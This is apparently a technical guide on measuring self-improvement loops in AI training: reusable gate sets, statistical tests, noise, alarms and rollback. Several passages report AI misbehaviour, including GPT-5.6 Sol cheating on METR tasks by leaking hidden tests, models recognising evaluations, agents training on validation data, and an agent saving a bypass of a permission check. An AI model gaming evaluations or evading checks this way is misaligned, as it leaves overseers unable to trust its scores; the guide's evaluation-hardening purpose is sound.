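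This feedback contains very little information. Over 100 rounds with eight candidates each and three promotions, there are about 83 million possible sequences of decisions, so the feedback reveals about 26 bits. Returning all 800 scores to one decimal place could reveal up to 8,000 bits, and the counting argument would then give no useful guarantee for a set of 2,000 tasks.

REUSE tests whether the candidate is better than the current system by counting the candidate's wins on the tasks where their results differ. If the candidate were no better, its chance of winning each of these tasks would be at most one half. The p-value is therefore the chance of getting at least that many heads by flipping a fair coin once for each of these tasks. For example, if the systems differ on 200 tasks and the candidate wins 123, the p-value is about 0.0007.

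**The error budget.** A p-value of 0.0007 is strong evidence from a single test, but a loop makes many tests, and the agent chooses later candidates in light of earlier decisions. In round t, after p promotions, REUSE gives each candidate an error allowance of

δ = α × 1/[t(t + 1)] × 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] ÷ [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the t − 1 earlier rounds ended in a promotion. Multiplying it by K^p, for the candidate promoted each time, gives the number of possible histories with p promotions. One further factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The two fractions after α divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions, so that all the allowances together never exceed α.

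If the history were fixed in advance, the agent would propose the same candidates whatever tasks the gate set contained, so an ordinary test of those candidates would be valid. But the gate set itself determines which history occurs, so REUSE makes the tests valid under every possible history at once, including those that never happened.

**The detection limit.** REUSE uses part of each allowance for the sign test and the rest to calculate a lower bound on the size of the gain. If it splits the allowance equally, the smallest gain it can reliably detect is roughly

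√(2 × d × ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the two systems differ. Take 2,000 tasks, eight candidates per round, 10% disagreement and α = 0.05. In round 1,

δ = 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.0016

and the limit is √(0.2 × 7.15/2,000), or about 2.7 points. In round 100, after three promotions,

δ = 0.05 × 1/10,100 × 1/20 ÷ (156,849 × 4,096) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁶

and the limit is √(0.2 × 36.2/2,000), or about 6.0 points. On the 200 tasks where the systems differ, this means that the candidate needs about 127 wins to 73 losses in round 1 but 160 to 40 in round 100.

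A single test on a fresh set of the same size, at the usual 5% level and 80% power, would detect a gain of about 2.0 points. Bringing the limit in round 100 back to 2.7 points would take about 10,000 tasks. If a language model's answers vary so much between attempts that two versions differ on 30% of tasks, the limits rise to 4.6 and 10.4 points.

A developer can lower them slightly by having the agent pick one candidate on development data and submit only that one. With K = 1, they are 2.3 points in round 1 and 5.3 in round 100. Combining several small improvements into one submission also makes sense, since REUSE would probably reject each one separately.

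Sun and colleagues prove that, for one family of promotion rules, the threshold has to rise at about this rate. Otherwise, a proposer designed to exploit the rule can eventually force a false promotion. An ordinary agent might cause far fewer errors, even under a looser rule.

The guarantee also assumes that the gate tasks are a random sample independent of the development data and the starting system, and that the gate releases only its decisions. A developer who looks at the gate scores and then suggests an idea to the agent breaks the second assumption.

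### The REUSE trial

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a standard dataset for predicting forest type from a table of measurements. In each of 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning program. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds and judged each promotion on 50,000 separate examples, counting it as false if it brought no gain on them.

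In the table, "best-of-K" promotes whichever candidate scores highest, as long as it beats the current system. "5% per candidate" requires each candidate to pass an ordinary significance test. "Equal shares" divides the 5% evenly among all 1,600 planned tests.

| Rule | Gate tasks | Final gain (points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 2,000 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
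| 5% per candidate | 2,000 | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 2,000 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Best-of-K | 10,000 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| 5% per candidate | 10,000 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Equal shares | 10,000 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

With 2,000 gate tasks, about 19% of best-of-K's promotions were false, compared with none of REUSE's, but the final gains were equal. The false promotions evidently did little damage, and some may have been harmless changes that fell just below zero by chance. In this trial, REUSE therefore produced a more trustworthy record of promotions than best-of-K, but not a better final system.

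Using any significance test provided much of the protection. The ordinary 5% test allowed only four false promotions among about 190, although it offers no guarantee for the whole run.

With 2,000 tasks, REUSE gained three times as much as the equal-shares rule. An easier test can't explain most of this difference, because with eight candidates per round, REUSE's test is the stricter of the two in every round after its first promotion. REUSE was probably judging better candidates. If so, the comparison doesn't show how the two tests would perform on the same candidates.

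The trial covers only tabular classification, where scoring is quick and unambiguous. Sun and colleagues name coding agents and further training of language models as next steps. In those settings, even 2,000 tasks for a gate set may be hard to obtain, let alone 10,000.

### Less overfitting than the theory allows

These procedures protect against the worst case, which ordinary research rarely seems to approach. Two studies from 2019, before language-model agents existed, support this. In one, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. So although the old scores overstated accuracy on new images, they were still a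 fairly good guide to which models were better, which is mainly what a self-improvement loop needs.

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked at more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Entrants could see their public rankings throughout, while a separate test set decided the final rankings. Comparing the two, the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

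In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether the same holds for AI agents. They had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight datasets, including images, text and census records. The agents could score each model on validation data but could not see the data itself. Even when the agents received exact scores for up to several hundred attempts, validation scores stayed close to scores on separate held-out data.

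They then gave the agent, instead of scores, a single bit indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, the final models did at least as well on held-out data as those from agents that had seen exact scores. This suggests that withholding scores does little to hinder the search, at least when the useful changes have large effects.

One-bit feedback also makes it possible to bound the error in measured accuracy. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

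Bertran and colleagues think reusing validation data does little harm because successful strategies are short. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the resulting strategy often consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of model and a training schedule, which cannot encode much about particular validation examples. To test this, they had one agent summarize a strategy in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

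The opposite happened when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score "at all costs". For some tasks, they also made the validation set smaller or added errors to the labels, which increases the benefit of memorizing. The agents did train on the validation examples, and in 38 of 102 cases the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. They also failed on 6 of the other 64.

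A developer could use the same method to look for leaks in a loop. If a fresh agent can't reproduce a gain from a short description, the gain may depend on information about the held-out tasks. The method would need testing on subtler leaks, though, since these agents had been pushed to cheat. It is also better suited to strategies that can be described in a few words than to a model whose weights have changed over many rounds.

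Choosing on the search portion did almost no harm in AIRA2, and in REUSE best-of-K's gate score overstated its final gain by only 0.4 points out of 7. But these experiments mostly used thousands of examples with definite labels, and none involved a judge marking open-ended work. With 500 tasks instead of 5,000, the guarantees above widen to about 7.5 and 15 points.

I would therefore worry first about the loop getting access to the answers, and second about repeated use of the tasks. If the answers are hidden and there are several thousand tasks, reuse probably biases a score by a point or two at most, but a downloaded answer key can make the score worthless in a single round.

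### Rules for using and replacing a set

How much a set can reveal should depend on its job:

| | Development set | Gate set | Sealed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Tasks, scores and failures | Keep or reject | Nothing |
| What the loop's developers receive | Everything | Keep or reject until the set retires | Nothing until they have fixed the final version |
| When to replace it | When it no longer shows useful failures | When its budget runs out or a task leaks | After one use |

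Permissions should enforce the limits on the agent's access to held-out tasks, because an agent can ignore instructions. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation files out of the agents' workspace and allowed access only through a program that returned the permitted answer. The scoring program should run on a separate machine or in a separate container, under an account the agent cannot use. Error messages should be restricted as carefully as scores, since a crash report may quote the task that caused it. If the agent needs the web, the developer can give it a saved copy of selected pages that leaves out the benchmark's own files. The developer should store records of held-out runs where neither the training pipeline nor the agent's memory can read them.

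A unique string of characters in every held-out file makes some leaks easy to find, because the string should never appear in training data or in an agent's output. Searching for the string won't find paraphrased tasks or copies that came from somewhere else.

**Logging.** For every use of the gate or sealed set, the log should record the time, the exact version of the system, who or what made the request, what the scorer returned and what decision followed. It should include failed and abandoned runs. A developer who tries 100 versions and logs only the best one will later correct for one comparison instead of 100. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

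**Rotation.** Replacing a gate set helps only if the replacement tasks are new. Splitting one set into several usually works less well than keeping it whole. In the REUSE example, the smallest gain that 2,000 tasks can detect in round 1 is 2.7 points. If the developer divides them into four sets of 500, the smallest gain each set can detect in its first round is about 5.3 points, nearly as high as the full set's limit after 100 rounds. It is better to keep one large set and collect more tasks while the loop runs, drawing them from the same population in the same way.

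When a new held-out set replaces the old one, the developer should score the starting system and the current one on both sets. Otherwise, if the new tasks are easier or harder than the old ones, the difference in difficulty would look like a change in the system.

Before the first round, the developer should decide how many decisions a gate set may be used for, and retire the set when it reaches that limit, just as the reusable holdout stops returning results when its budget runs out. A gate set should also be retired once the smallest gain it can detect is larger than the smallest gain worth having, since it would then reject nearly every useful change. A leak of even a few tasks justifies retiring the whole set, unless the log records exactly which tasks leaked and when.

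A retired gate set can be reused as development data, but the reverse is never possible because the agent has already learned from the development set. The strictest rule applies to the sealed set: if a disappointing result leads the developer to resume training, the next final score has to come from tasks nobody has used. Developers who expect to be tempted to resume training should draw two sealed sets at the start.

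## Telling a real divergence from noise

Suppose a loop's internal score has risen from 70 to 82 since the first round. The developer tests the starting model and the newest one on the same 1,000 held-out tasks. The new model solves 48 tasks that the old one failed and fails 40 that the old one solved. Held-out accuracy is therefore 0.8 points higher, which could reflect a small improvement, no improvement or a small decline.

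### Reading the two scores

Each task contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gain, as in the earlier calculation of how many tasks to collect. The standard error is

√[(0.088 − 0.008²) / 1,000] ≈ 0.94 points

so the 95% interval runs from about −1.0 to +2.6 points. By the sign test that REUSE uses, equally good models would produce 48 or more wins among the 88 disagreements about 23% of the time (p ≈ 0.23).

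The developer can't tell from this result whether the model has improved. Two equally good models would often produce it, and a true gain of 2 points would also fit. The data make a gain above 2.6 points unlikely, as well as a loss of more than about 1 point. This is enough evidence if the developer decided beforehand that a gain below 3 points wasn't worth having. If even 1 point would be worth having, the developer needs more tasks. With the same proportions of wins and losses, about 3,700 tasks would bring p down to 5%.

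These calculations need the result of every task, not just the two averages. If the developer had saved only the averages, say 60.0% and 60.8%, and treated them as independent, the interval would have run from −3.5 to +5.1 points. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate that this shortcut typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. To test whether compressing a model makes it worse, they applied the sign test to losses instead of wins. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a drop of 0.79 points across several benchmarks combined gave a p-value of about 0.00002. With enough tasks, a difference of less than a point can be strong evidence. In the worked example, equally good models would produce 40 or more losses about 83% of the time, so there is no sign of a decline either.

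Subtracting the held-out gain from the internal score's 12-point rise doesn't show that 11.2 points of the rise are false, because the two scores may not share a scale. The internal score might be a judge's average grade on practice problems, and a 12-point rise in that grade doesn't correspond to any fixed rise in held-out accuracy. The gains can differ even when both scores are percentages of right answers and the loop is working. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, the share of practice answers that matched the answer key rose from 78% in round one to 87% in round five. Over the same period, accuracy rose by 9.0 points on the GSM8K test problems but by only 5.1 points on the harder MATH-500. Subtracting the MATH-500 gain from the practice gain would suggest a divergence, but the gap only reflected a different kind of problem.

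The developer should therefore compare trends, which requires a series of measurements. The worrying pattern is a held-out score that flattens or falls while the internal score keeps climbing. Two charts, one above the other with the same horizontal axis, work better than a single chart with two vertical scales, because the choice of scales can make a gap appear or disappear. The upper chart can show the filter's average score over all outputs and the share it accepted. The lower chart can show the held-out gain over the starting model, with its interval, and the frozen control.

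At each round, both charts must show scores for the same version of the model. The internal score for round five measures answers written before that round's training, so it should be compared with the held-out score of the model that round four produced.

### Alarms fixed in advance

The developer should test the model before the first round, after every round and at intervals during any long stretch of training. In the majority-voting run on DAPO, a test every 100 steps would have caught the peak and the start of the collapse. An early clean result does not justify testing less often later. *SimHack* (2026), a study of predicting reward hacking, points out that a model that hardly exploits its reward at first may discover an exploit during training and quickly come to rely on it.

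Before the first round, the developer can write down three alarms:

- **Stall:** the internal score has risen by a stated amount, but the upper end of the held-out interval is below the smallest gain worth having.
- **Decline:** the sign test on losses passes a stated threshold.
- **Faulty measurement:** the frozen control has moved outside its usual range, so the developer has to check the evaluation before interpreting the other scores.

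Repeated testing increases the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The tests in a loop share tasks and a starting model, so they are not independent and the true figure is lower. A simple, cautious correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests.

The number of planned tests can change the result. With one planned test and a minimum useful gain of 3 points, the stall alarm goes off in the worked example because the upper end of the 95% interval, 2.6, is below 3. With ten planned tests, the developer has to use a 99.5% interval, which runs from −1.8 to +3.4, and the alarm does not go off because 3.4 is above 3. A developer who chose the number of tests after seeing the data could get either result.

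An alarm also influences what happens next, so it has to use the gate set, not the sealed set. The scoring program can store the full held-out curve, report only whether an alarm has gone off, and release the curve once the gate set is retired. *VeriFine*'s loop applies a similar rule automatically.

### Noise that repeated testing hides

Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of error: *prediction noise*, because a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, and *data noise*, because a test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. A held-out curve that uses the same tasks every round shows only prediction noise. Suppose one model always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets 52. Repeating the test will always show the same two-point lead, but another 100 questions could easily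 reverse it.

Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. One run was ahead at every step, but when Wang treated the two runs' results as separate samples, noise could explain the lead. Comparing the runs task by task gave a lead of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised that to 3.5.

However, averaging across checkpoints could delay detecting a sudden collapse. Sampling several answers per task from a single checkpoint also reduces prediction noise, without mixing versions of the model. This can be very effective because prediction noise is often larger than data noise. On MATH-500, Wang found that the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

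Scores also vary from checkpoint to checkpoint during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and found a range of 1.7 points. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs with different random seeds. A developer can therefore use recent checkpoints to get a first estimate of the noise with little extra compute, though the study used small models in ordinary pretraining, not in a self-improvement loop.

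A frozen control measures noise in the loop's own evaluation. In every round, the unchanged starting model answers the tasks again, with the same prompts, length limit, server and grader as the trained model. Reusing its old answers would hide the effects of later changes to the prompts or server. If the control drops by 2 points in the week of a software update, the developer knows to check the update before blaming the training.

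In January, METR (2026) introduced new tasks and moved its coding evaluations to new software, then re-estimated the scores of 14 models. All 14 scores changed somewhat, though generally within the earlier margins of error. METR did not re-estimate the other 19 models, in some cases because they were no longer publicly available. A developer who uses a hosted model should find out how long the exact starting version will remain available, or start with a model whose weights can be saved.

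### The untrained model that seemed to learn

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much an unchanged model can appear to learn and forget. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds of 256 problems each. Three of their methods were forms of self-training. One fine-tuned the model on answers that matched an answer key, as in STaR, and another on answers that matched a majority vote. The third used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. They also used *distillation*, in which the model learned from correct answers written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Distillation brings in outside knowledge, so they used it to check whether the evaluation could detect a real gain.

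The three test sets were 200 problems from MATH-500, the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026, and 1,163 borderline problems that the starting model solved in some attempts but not others. The borderline problems came from a mathematics training set that Qwen3-8B had probably been trained on.

The untrained model answered the MATH-500 problems twice, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. The two sets of answers should have been identical, but the model solved 6 problems only on the second run and 9 only on the first. If the second run had come after training, a study comparing only these answers would have reported that training destroyed more than it taught.

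The main cause was batching. A server processes many requests together, and the grouping affects how it rounds numbers, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by running the same problems twice at each of two batch sizes. Between the two runs, 16 of 200 verdicts changed with 64 requests at a time, but only 4 changed with one request at a time. The verdicts also had little to do with ability. One number-theory problem counted as lost even though the model solved it in 90% of 128 sampled answers both before and after, and an algebra problem counted as learned even though the model's success rate on it fell from 13% to 2%.

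Next, they looked for problems the model had newly reached. Under a rule from earlier research, a problem counts if the starting model fails it in every attempt, here 128, and the trained model solves it at least once. When they tested the untrained model twice, it "newly reached" 7 of 25 AIME problems (28%), solving each exactly once in the second set of 128 attempts. Chance can easily produce this result. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and then a 72% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128.

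Requiring two right answers eliminated all seven but did not fully fix the problem. Xu and colleagues compared 11 evaluations of the untrained model with one another, in 110 ordered pairs. Across those pairs, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as newly reached, compared with 4.8% for a majority-voting run.

In all, they identified seven failures, each of which would have supported a false conclusion:

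| Failure | False conclusion | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer per problem | An untrained model loses more than it learns | Frozen control with 128 answers per problem |
| One success counts as newly reached | Majority voting newly reached 14% of unsolved AIME problems | The frozen control reached 28% |
| Fixed length limit | Distillation did the most damage | Counting cut-off answers |
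| Too few borderline problems | Two methods do not differ | A power calculation: the pilot produced 24 changes and needed about 249 |
| One training run | Majority voting destroys less than STaR | Two more runs, which both reversed the order |
| Ten prompts in a safety test | Self-training cut refusals of harmful requests by 10 points | Fifty prompts and repeated tests |
| One frozen comparison | Requiring two successes removes false gains | 110 frozen comparisons |

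### The repair and what survived it

To track gains and losses, Xu and colleagues replaced the single answer with a success rate over 128 answers. A problem becomes "solved" when its success rate reaches about 59% and "unsolved" when it falls below about 41%. Between those thresholds it keeps its previous status, so small fluctuations around 50% don't count as changes. On the borderline problems, the share that changed status between two tests of the untrained model fell from 18.9% with greedy answers to 0.8% with this method.

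To find improved problems on AIME, they dropped thresholds altogether. They pooled the 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 answers per problem, and compared the trained model's 128 answers with this baseline using Fisher's exact test. Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it twice. If training had changed nothing, the two successes could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536 answers, and the chance that both fell among the last 128 is

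(128/1,536) × (127/1,535) ≈ 0.007

A single success would have given 0.083, which is weak evidence. With only one baseline evaluation of 128 answers, reaching similar strength would have taken seven successes.

Testing 60 problems at the 5% level could produce three false improvements by chance. Xu and colleagues therefore used *false-discovery control*, which tightens the cutoff so that, on average, no more than 5% of the reported improvements should be false. They then treated each of the 11 baseline evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model, and they found no improvements in any of them.

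The baseline evaluations require no extra work, because every training run begins by testing the same starting model, but a study needs quite a few of them. With four, the estimate of the stricter rule's false rate could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used. It took nine to keep the estimate within 2 points of the final figure.

The AIME results after the repair are below. "Rarely solved" refers to 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

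| Method | Runs | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems improved, of 60 | Rarely solved problems improved, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, fine-tuning | 3 | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Answer key, fine-tuning | 1 | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Majority vote, reinforcement learning | 1 | +1.6 | 12 | 1 |
| Distillation | 3 | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |

Self-training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Distillation did too, but it also improved many problems the model rarely solved, by more than its larger overall gain would predict. Of the ten problems the untrained model never solved, distillation improved five and the self-training methods improved two, counting all runs together. That difference is not significant, so the study doesn't establish that either method gave the model new abilities.

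Some of the losses were real. On the borderline problems, fine-tuning with an answer key raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, with 149 problems learned and 106 lost. With majority voting, the model learned 145 and lost 88. An untrained model tested equally often typically "lost" 8. More than half of the losses under each method were larger than any change the untrained model showed on a single problem. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed these losses. The borderline set exaggerates how often such losses would occur on ordinary tasks, since Xu and colleagues chose problems that could easily go either way.

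The study covers one model family and three rounds of training, using small add-on weights instead of full retraining. The limits it reports on what self-training can do may not hold for longer or heavier training. The measurement failures are more general, because several of them also appeared in the untrained model.

### Warning signs that need no ground truth

Held-out tests take substantial resources, but a training program can record other signals with almost no extra work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends watching entropy, the spread of rewards and the KL divergence from a reference model, among other things. It reports that in most failed runs these signals become abnormal 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks, and it advises setting each alarm threshold before the run. In a quiet failure, however, the reward may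 never break. Even in the loud collapse on DAPO, the KL divergence gave little or no warning.

A spike in the KL divergence between a model and its starting point can reveal that training has become unstable. But, as Wang and colleagues point out, KL divergence combines every kind of change into one number, so a simple trick may barely change it. Suppose a judge favors answers that open with a certain word, and the model goes from opening with it 1% of the time to always doing so. This adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the KL divergence of the whole answer, which is less than 0.01 per token if the answer is 500 tokens long. A large divergence doesn't prove harm either, because learning something useful also moves a model away from its starting point.

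Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cautions that low entropy means a model's text is predictable to the model itself, not that the text is correct. Entropy can fall because the model has learned a sound method or because it has settled on a wrong answer. The usual average over tokens can also miss a change in the final answers. If a model words its solutions in many ways but always ends with the number 1, its token entropy may look normal even though its answers no longer vary.

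**Spread of rewards.** A shrinking spread can mean that learning is about to stop because, as in the DAPO run, problems whose answers all earn the same reward teach the model nothing. But the spread can also grow while the model is failing. In one of Xu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs on AIME-level problems, the number of problems with mixed rewards rose from 135 to 217 as the model collapsed, because its answers to the same problem no longer agreed. In another run, the majority votes became more unanimous and more accurate, rising from 78% to 85% right, but after the next update 96% of the model's test answers hit the length limit.

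Answer length and repetition would have given an earlier warning in that second run. After the first update, accuracy on AIME had risen from 18% to 30%, which looked like a success, but the share of answers that hit the length limit had also jumped, from 4.5% to 47%. The run collapsed one update later.

The same signs can appear before training starts. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a method in which a teacher model rates the student's own answers. The study sorted the untrained student's answers into ten groups by rating. In one setting, the highest-rated answers were more often right and shorter. In a setting that later collapsed, the highest-rated group was almost never right, and its answers were long, repetitive and often cut off. Such answers were rare at first, but the high ratings made them more common during training. A developer can check for these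 signs by sorting a loop's first batch of outputs by the filter's score and reading the top tenth before training on any of it.

An alarm for rising length misses failures that make answers shorter, and it could stop a loop that has only taught the model to show more of its work.

Wang and colleagues add that developers often use such signals to stop training early or build them into the reward, which turns the signals into targets. If a loop penalizes long answers, for example, normal length is no longer much evidence that the loop is working. It is safest to use these signals to trigger an extra held-out test, not to choose which version to keep.

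### When the held-out score is wrong

Most evaluations cap answer length and count an answer as wrong if it is cut off before its conclusion. In *Phantom Gains*, the distilled model picked up its teacher's wordy style, and the share of its answers to borderline problems that hit the 2,048-token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. The model seemed to lose the ability to solve 177 problems and gain it for 161, the worst balance of any method in the main comparison. But among the answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%.

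That second comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because the model is more likely to finish its answers to easy problems. Some cut-off answers must have been counted as right, since overall accuracy was still 54.6%, perhaps because the model had stated its result and then kept writing. The AIME tests, which allowed 8,192 tokens, are better evidence that distillation helped.

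A token limit can also inflate a measured gain. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* gave a reasoning model at most 2,048 tokens per test answer and trained it on solutions of at most 1,536, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the limit. This is less likely to explain why the stricter filter did better than the answer-only one, because the same limits applied to both.

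The developer should record the share of cut-off answers for every version, including the frozen control. If that share changes noticeably, the developer can re-evaluate both models with a much higher length limit to see whether ability changed or only length. When the claim specifies a length limit, cut-off answers are real failures, but the developer should still report how many there were.

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. If training makes a model better at recognizing tests, its held-out score can change while its behavior in ordinary use stays the same. A frozen control doesn't correct for this, because the starting model may not recognize the test.

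A model's awareness of being tested is less likely to distort the results if the tasks look like ordinary requests. Checking a sample of the model's work in real use also helps. If the model writes out its reasoning, people can search it for remarks about being tested. METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training puts pressure on a model to hide its intentions. A loop whose filter rewards or punishes that reasoning could also make it less reliable as evidence. METR warned that if future models appear to misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection, and that an outside evaluation before release cannot rule this out.

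METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of them by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the work. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

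The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is neutral. Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which were among the most informative. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. From other benchmark results and the general trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR states that the review didn't change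 its conclusions.)

A few such cases could reverse the result of the worked example. If the new model got 15 of its 48 wins by reading the hidden tests, counting those as failures leaves 33 wins against 40 losses, which turns the gain of 0.8 points into a loss of 0.7. Before the first round, the developer should decide how to count cheating. The developer should also examine a sample of successes as well as failures, and calculate the result under all three rules. If the rules lead to different conclusions, the developer has to close the loophole and run both models again.

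## Finding the fault and repairing the loop

Once an alarm has gone off and the frozen control has ruled out a faulty measurement, the developer has to assume that the loop is selecting the wrong things. Rewriting the filter straight away is tempting, but it can destroy the evidence of what went wrong, and it leaves in place whatever the loop has already learned. A safer order is:

1. Stop promotions, and save every checkpoint, output and version of the filter.
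2. Go back to the last checkpoint that the held-out score supports.
3. Find the faulty part.
4. Repair it, and test the repair separately.
5. Restart the loop with new gate tasks if the repair work has used the old ones.

### Stopping and going back

Repairing the filter doesn't remove mistakes the loop has already built on. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own improvement procedure. The benchmark contained planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, so the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary held-out tasks, even after the loop had continued on a clean benchmark.

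Rolling back the loop means restoring everything that carries over between rounds, including weights, training data, prompts, stored notes and tools. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that saves a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. Deleting the skill may not be enough if another model has since trained on work that used it.

The checkpoint with the highest held-out score isn't necessarily the one to restore. In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026) ran 20-round loops on a model that detects faked medical scans. The model's weights stayed fixed. In each round, it studied its errors on 40 labelled images and proposed changes to the notes and small image-analysis programs it used. Across 18 configurations of the loop, accuracy on a 200-image test ended an average of 3.0 points below its best round. Chance alone would produce a gap of about that size if all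 20 rounds had produced equally good systems and any two of them disagreed on 10% of the images, so the gap may not reflect a late decline.

A better choice is the latest checkpoint before the trend turned, as long as it and its neighbours together show a clear gain over the starting model. If no checkpoint meets that condition, the developer should go back to the starting model.

Chen and Feng also tried an automatic rollback, which restored the best earlier version whenever the test score fell by more than 3 points. In single runs, final accuracy was 82.5% with the rollback and 87.0% without it. They conclude that the rollback discarded real learning, which may be true. But chance can easily produce a 3-point drop on 200 images, so the rule would often have restored an earlier version when nothing was wrong.

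### Testing the scorer

A bug is the easiest explanation to check. In MedForge-RSI, every proposed change had to pass a two-stage acceptance test. The first stage compared the detector with and without the change on the current round's images and rejected the change if it reduced the number of correct answers. The second made the same comparison on 100 separate images but allowed at most one fewer correct answer.

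For one batch of runs, the scoring code received the images and the detector's outputs in the wrong order. It looked for a label in the output and a prediction in the image record, found neither, and treated the two missing values as a match. Every answer therefore counted as right, with or without the proposed change, so every proposal tied and passed. The reported accuracy stayed correct because separate code computed it. The clue was an impossible entry in a decision log, which showed 100% accuracy for a system that had recognized none of the real images and none of the fakes.

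With the bug, the configuration that later reached 87.0% finished at 69.5%. Chen and Feng attribute the whole 17.5-point difference to the acceptance test, but three working runs of that configuration ended at 87.0%, 76.5% and 74.5%. Compared with the 79.3% average of those runs, the bug lowered the score by about 10 points. The unimproved detector scored 79.5%, so in this configuration the test seems to have done more to prevent harm than to produce gains.

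MedForge-RSI now includes a health check. Before relying on a round's acceptance test, the system reruns the current detector, without the proposed change, on images it has just classified correctly. If the detector gets fewer than 70% of them right this time, the system ignores the test for that round.

Chen and Feng present the 70% floor in one place as a response to the swapped arguments, but elsewhere they connect it to a different failure, which it fits better. In another configuration, seven changes that had each passed alone combined to make the detector call far too many images real. It ended up classifying 94% of real images and 72% of fakes correctly, so its overall accuracy of 83.0% looked acceptable. According to Chen and Feng, it then scored near zero on the acceptance images with or without a new proposal, so no proposal could fail for making it worse. A 70% floor catches a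 score near zero, but it can't catch a scorer that marks everything right, because 100% is above the floor.

When a health check fails, the system admits any proposal that runs without errors and relies on later usage statistics to remove the bad ones. This is also risky, and stopping promotions would be safer.

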